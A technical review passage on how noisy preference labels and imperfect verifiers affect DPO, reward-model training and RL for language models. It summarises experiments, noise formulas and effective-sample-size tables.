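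For DPO, the classical rules InfoMax, which looks for uncertainty, and double Thompson sampling, which comes from the theory of dueling bandits, both did worse than random choice. The method in the last row always pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model and assumes that the large model wins. Its labels therefore contain no new information about anyone's preferences, yet it produced the best DPO model. This suggests that the classical rules did badly because DPO benefits from clear examples of good and bad answers, whereas optimal design is meant for measuring rewards. For training a reward model, the same pairs with their assumed winners were far worse than random ones.

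Active selection can lose its advantage over random choice when all the candidates come from the model under training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO. Its active method chose the prompts on which the model's responses varied most, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy. Across several AI judges, this method did not consistently improve win rates over random choice, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

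Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, and some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy rose by an average of 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their result doesn't rule out others.

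The difference in candidate responses explains part of the disagreement. Responses from 30 models vary widely in quality, so the choice of which ones to compare can matter more than it does when they all come from a single policy. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because Asghari and colleagues also sampled from the current policy. However, they used a separate reward model with its own estimate of uncertainty, and found that methods without a reward model were not competitive.

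Zhao and Jun's greedy rule also did better than random choice, in a simpler setting where only the last layer of a reward model was trained. On Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it gave the most accurate reward model of the six methods they tested. D-optimal selection did well early but then stopped improving, while choosing the closest pairs started slowly and nearly caught up. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses, the greedy rule again did best, though some of its advantages were within the margin of error.

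At $10 per comparison, cutting 60,000 labels to 10,000 would save $500,000, which would pay for a lot of extra computation. Before relying on such a saving, a developer can choose part of the first batch at random, then train one reward model on the random pairs and another on the selected ones. Random pairs are also needed for testing, because a reward model's accuracy on unusually hard or easy pairs doesn't measure its accuracy on typical ones.

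## What experiments with controlled noise show

The theory predicts how regret should rise as labels get noisier. To test this, researchers need labels with a known amount of noise and a measurable true reward. Human annotators provide neither, so researchers simulate the annotators.

### How the experiments work

The cleaner design has four steps:

1. Take a large reward model and treat its scores as the true reward.
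2. Have a smaller language model write pairs of responses, and label each pair according to those scores.
3. Reverse a chosen share of the labels and train the smaller model on the result.
4. Score the trained model's responses with the large reward model.

A cheaper design starts from an existing set of human comparisons, treats its labels as correct and reverses some of them. The total noise is then unknown. If a share q₀ of the labels was already wrong and the experimenter reverses a share q₁ at random, the total flip rate q satisfies

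1 − 2q = (1 − 2q₀)(1 − 2q₁).

If a quarter of the labels were wrong to begin with, reversing 40% at random brings the total to 45%.

Both designs can measure how much a given amount of random noise harms a given training method. They provide little evidence about the mistakes of real annotators, which may not be random. The first design treats the large reward model's preferences as correct, so it can't detect any bias in them. Those preferences may also be easier for another neural network to learn than a person's.

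A 50% flip rate is a useful control because the labels then carry no information, so any remaining improvement must have another cause. Several of the experiments below stop at 40%.

### How often real judgments disagree

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) conducted an early systematic study of this kind for language models in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. To choose realistic noise levels, they collected figures from earlier work on how often judgments differ from a reference, such as experts' choices.

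| Judge | Dataset | Disagreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench (questions for chatbots) | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| AI judges | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (answers to questions) | 35% |

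These are not flip rates, because the reference can be wrong too. Suppose two equally reliable judges each err with probability e, independently of one another. They disagree with probability D = 2e(1 − e), which rearranges to

(1 − 2e)² = 1 − 2D.

If a judge and the reference disagree 30% of the time (D = 30%) and both err equally often, each errs about 18% of the time, and 10,000 labels from one of them are worth about 4,000 clean ones. If the reference is always right, the judge errs 30% of the time and the same labels are worth 1,600 clean ones. Disagreement can understate the error rate, since judges who share a bias agree even when both are wrong.

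### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues studied two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter scorer on human comparisons and used its scores as the true reward. A 770-million-parameter model wrote four pairs of responses to each prompt. They trained this model with DPO on the noisy labels and measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the scorer rated its response above the starting model's.

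Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%. With completely random labels, the win rate fell below 50%, so the gains at lower noise rates came from the labels.

The next table applies the factor 1/(1 − 2q)² to a fixed number of labels. The last two columns give the predicted regret relative to training on clean labels, for the two main rates at which regret can fall with n.

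| Flip rate | Clean labels that 100 are worth | Relative regret, 1/√n rate | Relative regret, 1/n rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 64 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 36 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 16 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 45% | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose the limited number of labels lowers the win rate by two points even when the labels are clean. At the 1/√n rate, the loss would be five points with 30% of labels flipped, ten with 40% and 20 with 45%. The measured curve bends in the same way, but the agreement is loose. A win rate is not regret, both columns bend upwards, and near 50% both formulas exceed any possible loss. The curve therefore supports the general idea that noise shrinks the effective sample size, but it isn't enough to tell which rate applies.

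Besides random flips, Gao and colleagues used Bradley-Terry choices at a raised temperature (1/b) and Gaussian errors added to the scores. Reversing 30% of the summarisation labels took a temperature of 1.75, reversing 40% took 3.9, and reversing 45% took 8. When noise is high, the information in a label is proportional to b², so raising the temperature from 3.9 to 8 cuts it about fourfold. This matches the fourfold fall in (1 − 2q)², from 0.04 to 0.01, as the share of reversed labels, q, rises from 40% to 45%.

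Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise at equal noise rates. This is a little surprising, because Bradley-Terry and Gaussian noise mostly reverse close pairs, which matter less. For a linear reward with normally distributed gaps, a fit that averages the difference vectors needs about 2.4 times as many labels under random flips as under Bradley-Terry noise when each reverses 40% of labels. But switching from random flips to Bradley-Terry noise then has the same effect as lowering the random flip rate from 40% to about 35%, and five to ten runs may not be enough to detect that difference.

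Filtering helped with some kinds of noise but not others. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs for which the scorer's confidence in the winner met a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4, they discarded more than half of the data and still got better models under Bradley-Terry and Gaussian noise. Filtering didn't help with random flips, because they are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. Very strict thresholds made results worse because they left too little data. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help, and more dropout, another common safeguard against overfitting, made results significantly worse.

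In principle, close pairs contain useful information, so a method that weighted them properly would gain nothing by discarding them. The benefit of filtering fits Melikidze and colleagues' finding that DPO learns best from pairs with a clear winner. However, Gao and colleagues filtered with the true scorer. A developer would have to use an estimate of it, which would remove some pairs that should be kept.

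### When correcting the loss helps

The experiments published with rDPO in 2024 come close to measuring simple regret. In one of them, GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and an existing sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The training set had 10,000 comparisons between reviews whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and 40% of the labels were flipped at random. The table gives the average score of the final model's reviews.

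| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model, then PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Since no review can score above 1, ordinary DPO had a simple regret of about 0.12, and rDPO reduced it to about 0.01. By the (1 − 2q)² measure, the flipped labels held only as much information as 400 clean ones. Correction can't add information, so that amount must have been enough for this easy task, and ordinary DPO's regret came mainly from how it used the labels.

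These numbers support only tentative conclusions, because the score of ordinary DPO went from 0.93 after 200 training steps to 0.72 after 400 and back to 0.88 after 600, and the published spreads describe variation between reviews, not between training runs. In a second test, on Anthropic's dialogue data with no added flips, the benefit was smaller. Assuming a flip rate of 10%, rDPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B over its starting point by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO.

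Nishimori and colleagues got a different result. They trained Llama-3.2 3B Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from either Anthropic's dialogue data or UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's response was more helpful than a reference response. They gave rDPO the exact rate of added flips. The last column for each dataset shows DPO with the symmetric sigmoid loss.

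| Added flips | Dialogue: DPO | rDPO | Sigmoid | UltraFeedback: DPO | rDPO | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5% | 84.4% | 85.8% | 60.3% | 60.4% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 81.6% | 84.4% | 58.3% | 58.1% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 83.9% | 57.0% | 56.6% | 62.8% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 55.2% | 60.7% |

On the dialogue data, reversing 40% of the labels cost plain DPO only 4.9 points, and rDPO did no better.

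### Why 40% flips cost only five points

Noise already in the data makes the small drop harder to explain, even though a little more noise might be expected to matter less when many labels are already wrong. Im and Li cite estimates that 25% to 30% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data are wrong. With q₀ = 25%, the formula for combined flips gives total flip rates of 25% without the added flips and 45% with them. That range covers the steep part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. The 20,000 labels would be equivalent to 5,000 clean ones before the added flips and only 200 after.

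Random flips at rates below 50% don't change which response in a pair wins more often. This explains part of the result because it gives reason to expect some improvement at every such rate, but it doesn't determine how much.

The win rate understates some of the damage. Gao and colleagues compared each trained model with its own starting point, so a useless set of labels should give a win rate near 50%. Nishimori and colleagues compared theirs with reference responses from the dataset. Their model already followed instructions and had then learned to imitate the preferred responses before DPO began, so its win rate might have been well above 50% without DPO. If that starting rate was 75%, for example, the added flips removed about half of DPO's gain. Results for either the starting model or a run with 50% flips would settle the question, but the main results include neither.

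Random errors by the judge also make differences look smaller than they are. If GPT-4o-mini reversed a fifth of its verdicts at random, every measured difference would be 60% of the real one, and the measured drop of 4.9 points would correspond to a real drop of 8.2, which is still small.

The number of labels may matter most, because returns to extra labels diminish quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a scorer with 70 billion parameters, then used each model to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest true reward reached, measured as a gain over the reference policy, grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. At 40% flips, 20,000 labels are worth 800 clean ones. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), losing 96% of the effective labels would reduce it by only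 18%:

| Flip rate | Clean labels that 20,000 are worth | Gain, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 100% |
| 20% | 7,200 | 95% |
| 30% | 3,200 | 90% |
| 40% | 800 | 82% |
| 45% | 200 | 73% |
| 49% | 8 | 46% |

This curve is also flat at first and steep near 50%. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the experiments fitted a constant as well as a slope and used separate reward models instead of DPO. But it shows how a huge loss of information can occur with only a modest loss of quality.

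rDPO probably failed to help because training was short. Nishimori and colleagues made a single pass through the data. At the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference policy, a label pushes the implied gap with a force of 0.5 under DPO, 0.5/(1 − 2q) under rDPO and 0.5·(1 − 2q) under label smoothing. At q = 0.4, these forces are 0.5, 2.5 and 0.1. They all point the same way, and optimisers such as Adam mostly cancel constant factors in their size. The three methods behave differently only once the implied gaps are large, which may not happen within one pass.

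Longer training makes flips more harmful. In a separate test, Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network to tell which of two images showed the larger handwritten digit, going through 10,000 comparisons 100 times. With the ordinary loss, accuracy fell from 89.8% without added flips to 58.3% at a 40% flip rate, presumably because the network memorised reversed labels. With the sigmoid loss, which limits the influence of any single label, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 68.8%.

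### Noisy labels that beat clean ones

On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss with 40% of labels flipped (60.7%) did about as well as DPO with none flipped (60.3%). *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) reports a similar result for a method that gives full weight to every comparison the current model ranks the same way as the label, and less weight to those it ranks the opposite way. In fine-tuning with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the method's win rate did not fall as flips increased, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels.

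No loss function can extract more information from flipped labels than the clean ones contained, so the likelier explanation is that DPO uses its labels poorly even before any are flipped. Some of the "clean" labels are wrong or record near-ties, and DPO gives the most weight to the labels that most contradict the model being trained. A loss that ignores such labels helps at every flip rate, including zero. Flat curves from these methods are therefore encouraging for practice but a weak test of the theory, which concerns how performance changes when a method already uses its labels efficiently.

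Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss with the same property differently. They work out how flipped labels distort the best-fitting reward model, then invert the distortion. Up to a constant, the result is the likelihood that accounts for flips, which Weng and colleagues showed to be a near-optimal loss. A label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect on it. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several datasets.

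Wang and colleagues also prove that assuming too high a flip rate does no harm if clean labels always favour the better response. Under Bradley-Terry noise, such a guess can imply an infinite gap, but their assumption makes that the right answer. For a pair on which people really do split 80 to 20, an infinite gap is wrong, so the earlier warning about overestimating the flip rate still applies.

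### Accuracy can hide the damage

Many experiments measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it agrees with the label. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data with 0% to 50% of the labels swapped. For one of the models, accuracy stayed above 61% up to a swap rate of 30% and fell to chance only at 50%. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank steadily as the swap rate rose, as the theory of uncorrected flips predicts.

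An accuracy of 61% is better than it sounds if the test labels are noisy. If 25% to 30% of them are wrong, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 70% to 75%. Mild noise also has little effect on accuracy. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which few quality checks would detect, but it changed the model's preference on 11% of pairs. When the labels were purely random, the scores followed the length of the responses, so a developer who optimised against such a model would get longer answers instead of random ones.

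Noise percentages also mean different things in different papers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies reward models trained on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 53.2% when all of them were. Shifting the grades systematically had less effect, with accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. When there are only two options, a random label is right half the time, so replacing 25% of labels at random is the same as flipping 12.5%, which leaves 56% of the information.

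### Noise that depends on the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) handles flip rates that vary between pairs by training a neural network to estimate each label's flip probability from the content and how the two responses relate. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) instead use a symmetric loss based on the share of pairs that a reward function orders correctly. They prove that with unlimited labels, noise that varies between pairs doesn't change the best reward function as long as every pair's flip rate is below one half.

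Their experiments used preferences about simulated robots, landers and racing cars, with no labels deliberately flipped, so they don't test the theorem directly. One result does show how contradictory labels can stall training with the ordinary loss. Muslimani and colleagues labelled 1,429 pairs of recorded laps in a racing game by lap time and learned a single number, the reward for progress along the track. Some pairs didn't fit any value of that number. With the ordinary loss, their strong effect on the learned reward cancelled that of the other pairs, and the reward settled at 0.5. With the symmetric loss it reached 7.0, and the resulting driver's average lap was about seven seconds faster. The labels on the pairs that didn't fit were correct, but the model was too simple to fit them, which affected training much as noise would.

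Models also tolerate more noise when the two kinds of example are farther apart. Im and Li trained versions of Llama on statements that express or reject a given attitude, reversing up to half of the labels. Accuracy fell sooner for "desire to remove safety precautions" than for "willingness to make acausal trades". In Llama-3.1-8B, the average internal representations of the two kinds of statement were 5.1 units apart for the first attitude and 18.3 for the second. The instruction-trained version separated the statements more widely for both attitudes and was more robust, while a smaller model did worst. A single noise curve therefore can't describe every task and model.

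### Automatic checkers that make mistakes

Much recent training replaces the reward model with an automatic checker, which runs code against tests or compares a mathematical answer with a key. A checker can err in two ways. It accepts a wrong response with probability f₊ (a false positive) and rejects a right one with probability f₋ (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that, when training compares each response with others to the same prompt, as GRPO does, these errors scale the learning signal by

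J = 1 − f₊ − f₋.

If both error rates equal q, J is 1 − 2q, the same factor as for flipped preferences. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones has J = 0.6, the same value as a flip rate of 20% gives.

Experimental results conflict on how serious a problem noise is. One view is stated in the title of a 2026 paper, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

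A model trained on clean data kept improving, while models trained with 50% noise did clearly worse. Five newer algorithms designed to improve on GRPO did no better than GRPO on the same noisy data. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, training on noisy data showed signs of collapse after 400 steps.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes the opposite view, but it also cites a 2025 finding that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the reward signal is incorrect. An improvement under heavy noise therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from the correct part of the signal, so a run with uninformative rewards is a useful control.

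Different kinds of error may explain part of the disagreement. If a checker errs independently on each response, sampling more responses to the same problem averages the errors out, and J describes the loss well. A wrong answer key causes every correct response to that problem to be rejected, so more samples repeat the mistake, as with the biases that no amount of data removes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) isolates independent errors by treating test results on about 10,000 programming problems as the truth, then adding false positives and false negatives at chosen rates, with five training runs per setting.

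### Varying noise and sample size together

Testing the factor 1/(1 − 2q)² requires varying both the flip rate q and the number of labels, because the factor implies that a noisy dataset should perform like a smaller clean one of a specific size. A noise curve at a single sample size can't confirm the factor, since many formulas produce a curve that is flat at first and then steep.

Im and Li come closest, though with artificial data. They drew 512-dimensional points from two clusters, trained a linear model on n = 200, 600 or 2,000 of them, and raised the flip rate q from 0 to 50% in steps of 2.5 percentage points, averaging 100 runs per setting. With larger samples, accuracy stayed high up to higher flip rates, as predicted. They did not check whether the curves coincide when accuracy is plotted against (1 − 2q)²·n. If they do, 2,000 points with 40% flips should give about the same accuracy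 as 200 points with 18% flips, since both are worth about 80 clean points. In their experiments with Llama, they varied only the noise.

For language models, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* varies the number of comparisons 500-fold but tests only two noise levels, clean labels and Bradley-Terry noise. The gain followed √(log M) in both cases, though somewhat less closely with noise. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99% of the variation with clean labels and 95% with noisy labels, and log M fitted the noisy results equally well. The theory behind the formula predicts that noise changes the gain at moderate sample sizes but not its growth at very large ones. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the variety of prompts grew with the number of labels, and the smallest dataset covered only two prompts.

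None of these studies tests the predicted factor directly on a language model. A direct test would train separate models on 2,000 clean labels, 8,000 with 25% flipped, 12,500 with 30% flipped and 50,000 with 40% flipped, all drawn from the same mix of prompts. If the factor is right, all four models should reach about the same true reward. The experimenter would need to correct the loss or retune the KL penalty at each flip rate, because ordinary training on flipped labels also shrinks the estimated reward gaps, which could make the results differ even if the factor is right. If a reward model supplied the labels, the experiment would need only computing time.
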